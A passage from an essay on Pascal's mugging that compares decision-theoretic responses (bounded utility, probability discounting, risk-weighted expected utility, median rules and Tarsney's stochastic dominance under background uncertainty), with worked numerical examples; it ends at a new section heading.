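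A limit between those extremes, such as 10^12 happy days, would hardly affect any decision in a human life, but it would still stop Pascal from giving his wallet to anyone he gave less than one chance in a trillion of keeping their promise. He doesn't have to derive the figure if it simply describes how much he wants a longer life, just as he doesn't have to prove how much he likes apples. This is harder to say about other people's lives, because their value isn't a matter of his taste.

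Pascal may still have reason to pay the mugger if he is unsure what the limit is. He already faced this problem when he gave some credence to there being no limit, but it can arise even if he is sure the limit is finite. Suppose he is 99% confident that the limit is 10^6 utils and 1% confident that it is 10^30. If he averages the two views, using one happy day now as the common unit, his effective limit is about 10^28. If his credence in the mugger's promise is 10^-16, the offer can then be worth up to a trillion utils.

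The average at least has a limit, and Pascal would be safe if that limit were low enough. This requires his credence in each higher limit to fall faster than the limits rise, and his credences in the mugger's promises failed to meet that same condition. He could instead drop the common unit and rescale each view so that its best outcome counts the same. The views with higher limits could then no longer dominate, but one happy day would be worth 10^24 times less on the second view than on the first. He also couldn't rescale a view with no limit, because it has no best outcome.

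## May remote possibilities simply be ignored?

Pascal could avoid these questions about the value of happy days by leaving his utility unlimited and ignoring the mugger's promise because it is so improbable. Philosophers call this probability discounting. The idea dates back to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who introduced the St. Petersburg game in 1713 and wrote that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls", as Kosonen reports.

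### Counting the promise as zero

Bradley Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero when making decisions, whatever the utilities. Otherwise, he says, we may very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason. According to Kosonen, he suggests a threshold of one in 2 quadrillion (5 × 10^-16), although he thinks people can reasonably choose others.

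Pascal's credence in the mugger's promise is 10^-16, which is below the threshold of 5 × 10^-16 for ignoring a possibility. He therefore assumes that the mugger won't keep his word, which raises the probability of losing the wallet for nothing to 1.

| | Expected utility, counting everything | Expected utility after discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for a promise of 10^18 days | 99 | −1 |
| Pay for a promise of a googolplex days | about 10^(googol − 16) | −1 |
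| Keep the wallet | 0 | 0 |

Paying is now a pure loss, however much the mugger promises. But the rule doesn't protect Pascal if his credence is above the threshold. If it were 6 × 10^-16, the offer of 10^18 days would be worth 600 utils and he would pay. Kosonen objects that a gamble just above the threshold seems no less fanatical than one just below it. A vague threshold might make this less awkward.

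Earlier writers set the threshold much higher. The naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000 because that is about the chance that a healthy man of 56 will die within 24 hours, and such a man doesn't worry about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* questions whether the habits of 56-year-old men show what is rational.

The same entry describes a weaker rule that the philosopher Nicholas Smith defended in 2014. He holds that for any gamble, a person may ignore outcomes less likely than some threshold above zero and still be fully rational. He argues that we ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, and no rule can demand infinite precision from the people who follow it, so we may also ignore outcomes whose probability is close enough to zero.

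Small errors are usually harmless because they make little difference to the result. But rounding Pascal's credence down to zero changes the value of the deal from 99 utils to −1, so the usual harmlessness of small errors is a weak reason for him to round.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a better reason for ignoring remote possibilities. Our evidence is usually too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, and this sometimes justifies treating their probability as zero. Pascal certainly has no evidence for 10^-16 over 10^-12 or 10^-20. However, coarse evidence doesn't favour zero over those figures either, and 10^-12 is 2,000 times Monton's threshold for ignoring a possibility.

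Nicholas Smith also permits Pascal to keep his wallet but does not require it. Pascal would be just as rational if he took the mugger's promise into account and paid.

### One risk or fifty million?

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Pascal's mugging points out that if you ignore every possibility below some threshold of probability, your verdict on a risk can depend on how you describe it. Suppose a disaster has a one in 100 chance of happening this century and is equally likely at any time. A century has about 52.6 million minutes, so the chance of the disaster happening in a given minute is about one in 5.3 billion. With a threshold of one in a billion, you would take precautions when you thought about the century, but you could ignore the danger for the next minute, and for every minute after that.

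Everyday risks raise the same problem. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates that crossing a road without looking carries a risk of roughly eight in a million. Someone who ignored that risk at one crossing a day for 60 years would face a total risk of about 16%.

The parts can also be different outcomes of a single act. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith (2022) imagines drilling into a wall that has a one in 20,000 chance of containing blue asbestos and the same chance of containing brown asbestos. With a threshold of one in 15,000, he could ignore each kind separately, but he would have to consider the combined one in 10,000 chance of asbestos.

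Dividing the possibilities as finely as possible doesn't help, because then every outcome may fall below the threshold. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) describes a game that pays K dollars, where K is a random whole number between −1 and some enormous N. The game is clearly worth playing, but each outcome is improbable enough to ignore. Martin Smith notes that the calculation then breaks down, because ignoring every outcome means assuming that none of them will occur.

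Kosonen mentions the remedy of treating outcomes of equal utility as a single outcome. This works in the asbestos case if both kinds are equally harmful, but not if one is slightly worse. It also doesn't help with Pruss's game, where every outcome pays a different amount.

Yoaav Isaacs raised a related objection to Nicholas Smith in 2016. He showed that Smith's rule, together with another principle Smith accepts, sometimes lets people take as much risk as they like for as little reward as they like. Suppose that pressing a button earns you a hundredth of a penny and has a one in a million chance of killing you. If you ignore risks below one in 100,000, you will treat each press as a gain with no risk. Five million presses would earn you £500, but you would have a 99.3% chance of dying before you finished.

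Nicholas Smith can reply that the threshold may differ between gambles. Anyone planning five million presses should treat them as one gamble and use a threshold low enough for the risk to count. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* similarly proposes adding up a risk over repeated exposures and adopting a policy based on the total. The chance of dying in a car crash on one drive is tiny, but over a lifetime it is about one in 100, which is a good reason to make a habit of wearing a seat belt.

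This is sensible, but it can also bring the problem back. If Pascal expects to meet a different mugger every night for 80 years, and each has an independent 10^-16 chance of being honest, the chance that at least one is honest is about 3 × 10^-12, far above Monton's threshold. Pascal can answer that the chances aren't independent, since none of the muggers could keep his promise if there is no magic. But he then has to decide which risks to add up before he can ignore any of them.

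Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the de minimis principle*, think that any threshold for ignoring small probabilities either leads us to ignore things we shouldn't, such as the certain death of a person, or requires information that ordinary people don't have. For example, if a lottery will kill one of a billion people, each person's risk is negligible, but someone is certain to die.

### Trimming the tails

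Kosonen compares several versions of discounting. Naive discounting deletes every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, so it treats a free ticket with a tiny chance of a prize as no better than no ticket, although the ticket can only help. Lexical discounting uses the deleted outcomes to break ties, so Pascal would take the ticket. State discounting ignores improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes. According to Barrington's *Deontological decision theory* (2022), ignoring states makes people indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a small risk of harm and the same risk of a much worse harm.

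Breaking ties is not always enough. Suppose a coin toss gives nothing on tails, and on heads gives one of 10^16 equally likely prizes, each worth a slightly different amount close to 1,000 utils. Each prize has a probability of 5 × 10^-17, so naive discounting ignores them all and values the toss at zero. A second toss gives 1 util on heads and nothing on tails, so it is worth half a util. Naive discounting therefore ranks the second toss higher, although the first gives about a thousand times as much on heads and the same on tails. Lexical discounting ranks them the same way, because there is no tie to break.

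Tail discounting fixes this problem. It ranks an act's outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends. Roughly, an outcome drops out if the chance of something at least as good, or of something at least as bad, is below the threshold. Only a few of the best prizes in the coin toss drop out, so the toss is still worth about 500 utils. Pruss's game keeps its value for the same reason. If one kind of asbestos is slightly worse than the other, the worse kind drops out, but the milder kind still counts because the chance of something at least that bad is one in 10,000.

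Pascal can still refuse the mugger, because paying gives him only a 10^-16 chance of the best possible outcome, 10^18 happy days.

But this assumes that nothing better could happen to him. Suppose that, whatever he does with his wallet, Pascal has a 4.5 × 10^-16 chance of a windfall even better than the mugger's reward. If he pays, his chance of something at least as good as 10^18 days is now 5.5 × 10^-16, which is above the threshold. The mugger's reward therefore counts, the deal is worth 99 utils, and Pascal hands over his wallet because of a possible windfall unrelated to the mugger. Independence, an axiom of expected utility theory, rules out such reversals, and Kosonen thinks that a money pump based on violating it is a serious challenge for discounters.

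Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for choosing which improbable outcomes to ignore, including tail discounting, either leads to verdicts much like the fanatic's or ranks some options in a circle. Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't avoid this dilemma.

### A threshold from one lifetime

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) tries to make the threshold less arbitrary. If we maximise expected utility because doing so gives good results over many similar bets, we can ignore bets that we couldn't repeat often enough for this to work. Suppose someone offers to create 10^100 happy lives, and you think the probability that they will do it is 10^-21. Even if you accepted one such offer every second for 60 years, or about 1.9 billion offers, there would be a 0.999999999998 probability that none of them was honoured.

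The essay therefore proposes ignoring an event if you would expect it to happen less than once in all the deals of that kind you could make in your lifetime. Its example compares three deals that someone could repeat over a lifetime of 1,000 units of time.

| Deal | Time each | Expected utility each | Chance of success | Expected successes in a lifetime | Total utility counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
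| A | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 333 | 2,000 |
| B | 3 | 10^(Graham's number) | 10^-14 | 3 × 10^-12 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 20 | 1/100 | 2 | 4,000 |

Always choosing C is best, despite B's enormous utility. By the same rule, Pascal should refuse the mugger, because even if he were mugged every night of his life, he couldn't expect a single payout.

The author admits that a cut-off of one expected event is probably too high, because someone following it would not wear a seat belt. Lowering it would solve that problem, but a reader replies that the new cut-off would just define the mugging away. The same reader proposes an "inverse lottery" in which 10,000 people take tickets. Each receives a dollar, except one, who has to pay $20,000. The average player loses about a dollar, but anyone who expects to play only a few times would ignore the chance of losing and take a ticket.

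The threshold also creates a sudden jump in concern. Someone who expects to live for 80 years would ignore a catastrophe that happens every 80.01 years, but if it happened every 79.99 years, preventing it could take over their whole life. Another commenter points out that nobody knows exactly how long they will live, so concern could fade gradually. However, a third tried to smooth the transition and found that a sufficiently terrible event keeps dominating decisions until its weight is almost exactly zero. Smoothing might only move the jump from once in 80 years to once in 8,000.

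The essay also asks whose lifetime should set the threshold. If ten billion people each met a mugger every night, and each mugger's honesty were independent of the others', humanity could expect a payout after about 2,700 years. Pascal could then ignore the promise when thinking about his own life but not when choosing a policy for everyone.

### Magic and snow in Los Angeles

Kaczmarek thinks the mistake is to treat the fantastic as merely very improbable. He compares two cases:

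- In Mugger, a shifty man promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic.
- In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. She promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days' time.

The man, whose offer depends on magic, and the warlord, whose game depends on snow, each ask for some pocket change. Kaczmarek would refuse the man and play the warlord's game, even if the two offers had the same expected value. A probability threshold can't explain this choice if the chances of success are similar. A threshold high enough to exclude the magic might also exclude the snow.

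He first tries to explain it by the distance between possible worlds, the ways things could have been. The more a world would force you to change your understanding of reality, the further away it is. Ten heads in a row is improbable, but it happens in a nearby world, where coins behave as they usually do. A world where invisible goblins pull objects to the ground would leave most everyday beliefs intact, but it is far away because it would overturn the laws of nature. Under this rule, you may ignore any world that is far enough away.

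Kaczmarek gives up this rule because people are often unsure which theory of the world is true. Suppose you think string theory and loop quantum gravity, two rival theories of gravity, are equally likely. Switching on a device in your garage will destroy the world if string theory is right and do nothing if loop quantum gravity is right. The disaster has a distance of 1 on string theory and 100 on loop quantum gravity, so its expected distance is 50.5. That seems far enough to ignore, but switching on the device would be wrong because it has a 50% chance of destroying the world.

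His other example has three possible events and three models of the world. You may ignore anything whose expected distance is more than 100.

| | Your credence | Distance of event 1 | Distance of event 2 | Distance of event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.49 | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| Model 2 | 0.49 | 200 | 100 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 0.02 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Expected distance | | 102.49 | 98.02 | 102.49 |

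You may therefore ignore events 1 and 3 and act as if event 2 were certain, although you give only 2% credence to the model that supports it. (The paper prints 98.2 for event 2, which doesn't change the result.)

His final rule is that you may ignore an outcome if it can happen only on models that together have a tiny share of your credence. Interdimensional magic requires such models, so you can treat Mugger as a certain loss of your change. Snow in Los Angeles is possible on models you do believe, so you have to calculate whether Moonshot is worth it. You can't ignore the device in the garage either, since half your credence is in string theory.

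Kaczmarek's rule stops the warlord from making up for an implausible story by promising more. Our ordinary understanding of the world limits what one person could deliver, so a mugger who keeps raising the offer must eventually make fantastic claims. The warlord might still be lying, and Kaczmarek doesn't claim that his rule prevents every swindle.

Kaczmarek would rather permit people to ignore outlandish outcomes than require them to. But if two outlandish bets are equally unlikely to pay, and one pays twice as much, this permission lets you ignore the larger prize, count the smaller one, and so take the worse bet. Requiring people to ignore both prizes would prevent this, and would also forbid Pascal to pay the mugger.

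### What needs explaining

Martin Smith decides whether a risk can be ignored by how much explanation the outcome would need. He would drive to the pharmacy for a friend's headache pills, despite a slight risk of killing somebody on the way. But he wouldn't get the pills by entering an innocent person in a lottery where one marked ticket means death, however many blank tickets there were. With enough blank tickets, the lottery would be less likely to kill anyone than the drive, so no probability threshold could allow the drive and forbid the lottery.

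A death on the drive would need a special explanation, such as failed brakes or somebody running into the road, but drawing the marked ticket would not, because it could come up as easily as any other. Smith ranks outcomes by degree of abnormality, starting at 0 for those that need no special explanation. He ignores outcomes above a certain degree and applies expected utility to the rest.

The abnormality of "A or B" is the lower of the abnormalities of A and B. If every ticket is equally normal and one must come up, each has an abnormality of 0, so the death lottery always counts. The rule also solves the asbestos problem, because if finding some kind of asbestos is normal enough to count, finding at least one of the two kinds must be too.

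In Smith's version of the mugging, a stranger threatens to start a nuclear war unless the victim hands over a wallet. Smith thinks the victim may ignore the threat, because it could be real only if something very abnormal were going on. *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* also considers a driver choosing between two shops. The route to one passes some diplomatic buildings, where a collision with an envoy's car might lead indirectly to nuclear war. Smith thinks the driver can ignore this possibility and compare prices. But he also permits people to count every possibility, so Pascal may still pay the mugger.

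Kaczmarek suspects that Smith's rule would let people ignore the snow in Moonshot. If so, anyone who would play the warlord's game has a reason to prefer Kaczmarek's rule. Neither rule lets people ignore a long shot with a known chance. Suppose Pascal knows the mugger's powers are real, and the mugger promises him 10^18 happy days if a coin lands heads 53 times in a row, which has a probability of about 10^-16. No sequence of tosses needs a special explanation or strange physics, so Pascal can't ignore the bet, and it is worth taking. Kaczmarek can accept this, since he wants to protect fanatics from muggers without making them give up fanaticism.

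Smith's rule has trouble with risks that add up. He describes a damaged roof that rests on 20 supports and will collapse if any one of them fails. If each has an independent 3% chance of failing, the roof has a 46% chance of collapsing. But if each failure would be very abnormal, so would the collapse, and the rule could let you ignore that risk and move in. A probability threshold would do no better, because one can divide the collapse into many small possibilities. Smith left the problem open in 2022. In *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, Smith (2026) reinterprets the theory in a way that he thinks partly meets the objection.

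### If the outlandish turned out to be true

Physicists may one day confirm something that now sounds like magic. Kaczmarek acknowledges that earlier views of the world were badly wrong, but thinks it is still reasonable to act on the best beliefs you have.

Someone who followed either rule could at least learn that the world was different from what they had believed. Yudkowsky's Muggle rejected his colleague's equations because they gave people on Earth too much influence. Under Kaczmarek's rule, the telescope data could raise his credence in the equations as usual. Once he no longer thought them a remote possibility, he would have to take their consequences into account.

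Martin Smith gets the same result because what counts as abnormal depends on the evidence. If you have no symptoms, you may ignore the possibility of Lyme disease when booking a holiday. After a tick bite, the disease would need less explanation, and a rash would need explaining if you didn't have the disease. Likewise, a hole in the sky would need explaining if the mugger had no powers.

The rules are less helpful to someone deciding whether to look for such evidence. Suppose a cheap experiment could test a theory that you think has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true but would bring enormous benefits if it were. Those benefits may be the only reason to run the experiment, but both rules could allow you to ignore them. If everyone ignored them, such a theory could be confirmed only by accident.

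One objection is that a scientific revolution of some kind is quite likely, so you can't ignore the possibility. On Kaczmarek's rule, whether you may ignore an outcome then depends on how specific it is. Only a tiny share of your credence in unknown physics goes to theories on which strangers trade happy days for wallets, so Pascal may still ignore the mugger. A vaguer outcome, such as a discovery that lets people live for a million years, could happen on many more theories. Their combined credence might be too large to ignore, even if you give each theory very little.

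Martin Smith's rule applies to these theories as it does to the supports under the roof. If every particular revolution is abnormal enough to ignore, so is the prospect that one of them will happen, however probable the history of science makes it. If that history makes a revolution normal, at least one particular revolution must be just as normal, and you would have to take that one into account even though you might not know which it was.

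## Do rules other than expected utility refuse the offer?

Kaczmarek and Martin Smith each ignore some possibilities, then calculate expected utility from the rest in the usual way. Pascal could instead ignore nothing, keep his credence of 10^-16 and his unlimited utility, and combine probabilities and utilities by a different rule.

### Weighting the chance of doing better

The best-known alternative is risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak defended in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). You start with the utility of an act's worst outcome, since you are certain to do at least that well. You then add the increase in utility at each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The weight rises from 0 for an impossible improvement to 1 for a certain one. If r(p) = p, the total is ordinary expected utility.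 A cautious person might use r(p) = p², so an even chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of its utility.

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, compares a certain $49 with a coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The toss pays $50 on average, but under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² it is worth only $25, so you would take the $49. Expected utility theory can also favour the $49, but only if each further dollar adds less utility than the last. Buchak's rule can favour it even if you value every dollar equally.

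Bostrom's mugger said his argument would work even if Pascal were averse to risk, and Buchak's rule bears him out. If Pascal pays for a promise of X happy days, the worst outcome is the loss of his wallet, and he has a probability p of doing better by X. Paying is therefore worth

−1 + r(p) × X

If r(p) = p², a probability of 10^-16 gets a weight of 10^-32. The offer of 10^18 days then adds only 10^-14 utils, so Pascal keeps his wallet. But if his credence stays at 10^-16 however many days the mugger promises, he will accept any offer above 10^32 days.

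A more cautious function only increases the number of days the mugger has to promise. With r(p) = p^100, that number is more than 10^1,600, which is still tiny next to a googolplex. This function would also make Pascal absurdly careful about ordinary bets. He would refuse to stake one happy day on a coin toss that could win him 10^30 of them.

Weighting does make it easier for payoff-sensitive credences to work. With r(p) = p², Pascal's credence in a promise of X days only has to stay below 1/√X, so a credence of 10^-51 would be low enough for a googol days. A complexity prior still falls far too slowly to meet this condition for a googolplex.

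Threats have the opposite effect. Suppose the mugger will inflict X days of misery with probability p if Pascal refuses, and that paying certainly prevents this. The worst outcome of refusing is −X, and Pascal avoids it with probability 1 − p. Refusing is worth −X × (1 − r(1 − p)), which is about −2pX when r(p) = p². A threat about half as large as the one needed to make an expected utility maximiser pay is therefore enough to make him pay.

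| Weighting function | Happy days a promise must exceed | Days of misery a threat must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p (expected utility) | 10^16 | 10^16 |
| r(p) = p² | 10^32 | 5 × 10^15 |
| r(p) = p^100 | 10^1,600 | 10^14 |
| r(p) = √p (risk-seeking) | 10^8 | 2 × 10^16 |

Risk aversion protects Pascal from Bostrom's mugger, who promises a reward, but makes him more vulnerable to Yudkowsky's, who makes a threat. Risk seeking helps a little against threats, but it lets the mugger get the wallet by promising a hundred million happy days.

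To refuse every promise and every threat, Pascal needs a weighting function that gives no weight to a 10^-16 chance of doing better and full weight to a probability of 1 − 10^-16. Such a function ignores the two ends of the distribution, much as tail discounting does. He could instead limit utility, and weighting would make this easier, because with r(p) = p² any upper limit below 10^32 utils would stop the promises. Baker has good reason to say that Buchak's theory has serious difficulty with fanaticism even when all the stakes are finite.

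### One bet or a hundred

Risk-weighting can also favor declining a single bet but accepting a series of such bets. Consider a coin toss that wins 2 utils on heads and loses 1 on tails. With r(p) = p², the toss is worth −1 + ¼ × 3, or −0.25, so Pascal declines. But a hundred tosses would leave him 50 utils ahead on average, with less than one chance in 2,000 of an overall loss. Under the same rule, the series is worth about 41.5 utils, so he should accept it.

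Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people, when they think about the larger series each decision belongs to, would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value. If that preference should also guide a single choice, Pascal should accept the coin toss even when he faces it only once.

This is persuasive for coin tosses, but a lifetime of muggings is far too short for the results to average out. Suppose that Pascal expects to meet 30,000 muggers, each with an independent 10^-16 chance of being honest. With r(p) = p², a policy of paying them all is worthwhile if each promises more than about 3 × 10^27 days, whereas a single mugger would have to promise more than 10^32. Pascal would therefore refuse 10^30 days from one mugger but pay 30,000 muggers who each made that offer. Anyone who uses Buchak's rule has to decide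 how many gambles to consider at once.

### Looking at the middle

Pascal could ignore averages and rank acts by their median outcome, the one he has at least an even chance of matching or beating. If he pays, the median outcome is losing his wallet, worth −1; if he refuses, it is an ordinary evening, worth 0. No promise changes this, because increasing a very unlikely reward doesn't change the median. Threats fail for the same reason, so the median rule succeeds where risk-weighting didn't.

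A rule could use a quantile other than the median. A cautious person could judge each option by the outcome 5% of the way up from the worst, and an optimist by the outcome 95% of the way up. If they paid, both outcomes would be a lost wallet. The happy days would count only if the rule used a quantile within the top 10^-16 of the distribution.

However, a quantile rule ignores much more than the mugger's offer. Suppose a button gives Pascal a 51% chance of one happy day and a 49% chance of years of agony. If he judges by the median outcome, he presses it, because the median is the happy day. Judging by the 5% quantile would stop him, but not if the chance of agony were 4%. It would also make him prefer one happy day for certain to a 94% chance of a thousand, because the 5% quantile of that gamble is nothing.

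Judging bets by their median outcome can give opposite verdicts when the same bets are taken alone and in groups. Suppose a bet has a 40% chance of winning 10 utils and a 60% chance of losing 1. The median outcome is a loss, so Pascal refuses it. If he takes three such bets together, he has a 78% chance of winning at least one, and his median result is a gain of 8. The reverse happens with a bet that has a 60% chance of winning 1 util and a 40% chance of losing 10. He would accept each of these alone, although the median result of taking three is a loss of 8.

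The same thing would eventually happen with muggers. If Pascal paid about 7 × 10^15 independent muggers, the chance that at least one kept his promise would exceed one half, and the happy days would then outweigh all the lost wallets. Nobody lives long enough to meet that many, so in practice the median rule protects Pascal from muggings, but it is much less safe for dangers he faces often.

In 2015, Stuart Armstrong proposed a variant online that he called the "Anti-Pascaline agent". The agent picks a small probability ε and treats the best outcomes, up to a total probability of ε, as no better than the outcome at the cut-off. It limits the worst outcomes in the same way, then calculates expected utility. If ε is one in a billion, the best outcome the agent counts from paying the mugger is a lost wallet, so the promised days add nothing. A 49% chance of agony still counts in full.

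Armstrong's agent applies this test to whole policies for its future behaviour, so it can take account of a small risk it will run many times, such as driving without a seat belt. But like any threshold, ε gives no protection against a mugger with a slightly more credible story.

### Better at every level

Like naive discounting, the median rule gives no value to some free tickets, even one with a 49% chance of a prize. This violates a principle called stochastic dominance, on which Tarsney (2019) builds a theory of choice in *Exceeding Expectations*. One act stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level.

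For example, one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket does worse if the coin lands heads. But both give an even chance of winning at least $1, and only the second gives any chance of winning $2, so the second dominates the first. If only the money matters, it is hard to think of a reason to choose the first. Buchak's rule and standard expected utility theory both rank the second higher.

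Tarsney proposes that rationality requires only that you avoid any act that an alternative dominates. Considered on its own, the mugger's offer then leaves Pascal free to pay or refuse, because neither act dominates the other. Paying gives him a better chance of gaining a million happy days, while refusing gives him a better chance of losing nothing.

A rule this weak rarely settles a choice. It would also let you choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000, because the first gives a slightly better chance of saving at least one person. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to treat the comparison between two acts as undefined whenever neither dominates the other.

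### How uncertainty about everything else helps

Tarsney answers that real choices come with background uncertainty. Someone who cares about the total value in the world doesn't know how much there will be apart from the effects of their choice. This uncertainty can make one act dominate another, even though the unknown amount is the same whatever they do.

His example is a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives and an even chance of causing one death. Measure the world's value in lives, and pick any total, say 1,000. There are two ways for the gamble to affect whether the world reaches it:

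- If the background total is between 998 and 1,000, saving two lives lifts the world to 1,000 or more.
- If the background total is between 1,000 and 1,001, causing a death takes the world below 1,000.

The first range is twice as wide as the second, and the gamble is equally likely to go either way. So unless nearby totals differ sharply in probability, taking the gamble makes the world more likely to reach 1,000. If the same is true of every other total, the gamble dominates doing nothing. Dominance is guaranteed if the probability density never changes by more than a factor of 2 over a distance of three lives.

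Tarsney proves a general version of this. Ignoring the background, one act may give a better chance of reaching some levels of value, while the other gives a better chance of reaching others. The first act's upside is the sum of its advantages across all levels, and its downside is the sum of the other act's advantages. The first act dominates if the ratio of upside to downside is greater than the largest factor by which the background density can change over the range of possible payoffs. In the example, the upside is 1 life and the downside is half a life, so the ratio is 2.

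For this to work, the background must meet several conditions:

- It must be independent of which act you choose and how that act turns out.
- The value of the outcome must be the sum of the background value and whatever your act adds.
- The tails of the distribution must be no thinner than exponential, which means that the density's proportional rate of change has a finite limit.
- The distribution must be wide compared with the stakes.

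A bell curve fails the third condition. If its standard deviation is 100 lives, then about 48 standard deviations below the mean, the density rises so steeply that the one-life range contains more probability than the two-life range below it. The gamble therefore increases the chance of falling to certain very low totals or below, so it doesn't dominate.

Tarsney thinks our uncertainty has heavy enough tails. Nobody knows an upper limit to the size of the universe. Under one prior cosmologists have suggested for finite universes, a minimum size 1,000 times larger is only about 100 times less probable. If we are also unsure whether the average life is good or bad, both tails of total value will be heavy. Even someone who prefers a thinner-tailed distribution should give some credence to a heavy-tailed one, and far enough out, the heavy-tailed one dominates the mixture.

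The background uncertainty needn't be very wide to settle ordinary choices. Tarsney supposes that you are 95% sure the background total is within 500 lives of zero, and that the distribution has exponential tails. You can take a gamble that has a 50% chance of causing one death, a smaller chance p of saving lives, and otherwise no effect.

| Lives saved if it succeeds | p at which expected value favours it | p at which it dominates doing nothing |
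|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | about 0.2523 |
| 2,000 | 0.00025 | about 0.0030 |

For the modest gamble, dominance requires almost exactly the same probability as expected value does, but for the long shot it requires a probability 12 times as high as expected value does. Someone who uses r(p) = p² also has to accept the modest gamble once it dominates, however cautious they are about it in isolation.

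### When Pascal may refuse

Paying the mugger raises the probability of reaching any given total by at most 10^-16, the chance that he keeps his word. But losing the wallet takes away one happy day, which leaves Pascal short of any total that his background would have only just reached. So if his background has more than about a 10^-16 chance of falling within some range one day wide, paying makes some total less likely and can't dominate refusing. This holds however many days the mugger promises, because the promise doesn't affect the chance that losing the wallet will matter.

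Suppose Pascal's uncertainty about his other happy and unhappy days has exponential tails on both sides, with 63% of its probability within s days of the centre. The table gives the credence above which he has to pay.

| Spread of the background, s | For a promise of 10^18 days | However large the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 10^4 days (about 27 years) | 10^-4 | 10^-4 |
| 10^9 days | 10^-9 | 10^-9 |
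| 10^16 days | 10^-16 | 10^-16 |
| 10^20 days | 10^-18 | 10^-20 |

If Pascal is unsure only about the next few decades of his own life, he may refuse the mugger at any credence below about one in 10,000, however much the mugger promises. When he maximised expected utility, he could keep refusing only if his credence shrank as the promise grew.

This threshold improves on the cut-offs that Buffon and Monton chose. It comes from the width of the background and the price of the wallet, so Pascal doesn't have to pick a figure. It also applies to the combined probability of all the good outcomes, so dividing those outcomes more finely makes no difference.

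The rule is still subject to Beckstead and Thomas's argument from small trades. With a background spread of 10^9 days, taking the first ten of Pascal's trades, each for ten times the days at a 1% lower probability, dominates refusing them, but taking the eleventh does not dominate refusing it. Pascal may stop there, even if the twelfth or the hundredth trade would still increase his expected days. But he may also continue, since Tarsney's theory permits him either to pay the mugger or to refuse.

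### Should distant galaxies matter?

Under Tarsney's theory, what you ought to do depends on your uncertainty about places you can't affect. This resembles the Egyptology objection to limits on total value. The online post *Introduction to expected value fanaticism* says that we don't need a telescope to decide what we morally ought to do.

Tarsney replies with a story about Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist. Methuselah can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Tarsney thinks either choice is reasonable. He then adds a magic box that will later add or subtract a random number of happy years, typically around 10,000. The safe choice now no longer guarantees Methuselah 100 happy years, and the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching any total he hopes for, so he should take the gamble. For a utilitarian, uncertainty about distant galaxies works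 like the box, because it makes no difference whose happy years they are.

The story makes this dependence on the background easier to accept, but anyone who rejects it has to pay the mugger. With a background spread of 10^20 days, paying for a 10^-16 chance of 10^18 days dominates keeping the wallet. If the background should make no difference to which act is better, paying must also be better without it. The same argument works for any finite gamble with a higher expected value, since a wide enough background will make it dominate. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* includes an argument of this general kind, that stochastic dominance and a principle called simple separability together imply fanaticism. It also presents an argument that dominance conflicts with a stronger form of separability, so a fanatic can't rely on both principles without limit either.

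The spread of the background matters most for Yudkowsky's version, where the victim cares about other people's lives. Tarsney considers a spread of a billion lives a conservative estimate for the universe. With that spread, if five dollars could otherwise save a thousandth of a life, the victim may refuse at any credence below about 10^-12. With a spread of 10^20 lives, the threshold drops to about 10^-23, and at Pascal's credence of 10^-16 the victim would have to pay if the mugger promised to save enough lives.

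Tarsney wouldn't count this against the theory. He thinks the case for choosing a dominant act is stronger than any intuition about long shots, so we would have discovered a surprisingly good reason to take the gamble. That seems right if the background is independent of whether the mugger is honest. But a world with an Operator of the Seventh Dimension is probably much larger and stranger than one without, so learning that the mugger was honest would change the victim's estimate of everything else. The proof then no longer applies, and whether paying dominates depends on how the mugger's honesty is related to the background.

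An infinite universe raises a further difficulty, because adding or removing a life may not change an infinite total. Tarsney has no full answer but points out that expected value does at least as badly in this case. Tarsney returned to background uncertainty in *Expected Value, to a Point*, a *Noûs* article that focuses on moral decisions.

Sempere would keep expected value and use dominance as a backup where expected value fails. For example, the St. Petersburg game and a version that gives 1 util more for every result both have infinite expected utility, so an expected utility maximiser has no reason to prefer either, but the second dominates the first. De Blanc's theorem implies that many of Pascal's expected utility sums are undefined, but dominance can still rule out some of his options. It rules out keeping his wallet only if paying gives him at least as good a chance of reaching every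 level of happiness.

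## Is it enough that people who pay will be exploited?

Tarsney's theory and the other rules treat the mugger's offer as if nobody would ever hear how Pascal responded. But muggers can talk to each other, and the Stranger in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue remarks that anybody could make Pascal this kind of offer at any time, since anyone can name a large number. If word gets around that he pays, more muggers will come, and nearly all of them will be lying. Pascal could therefore adopt a policy-level refusal, turning down even an offer that looked good on its own because a habit of paying would attract these liars.

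### A hundred muggers at the door

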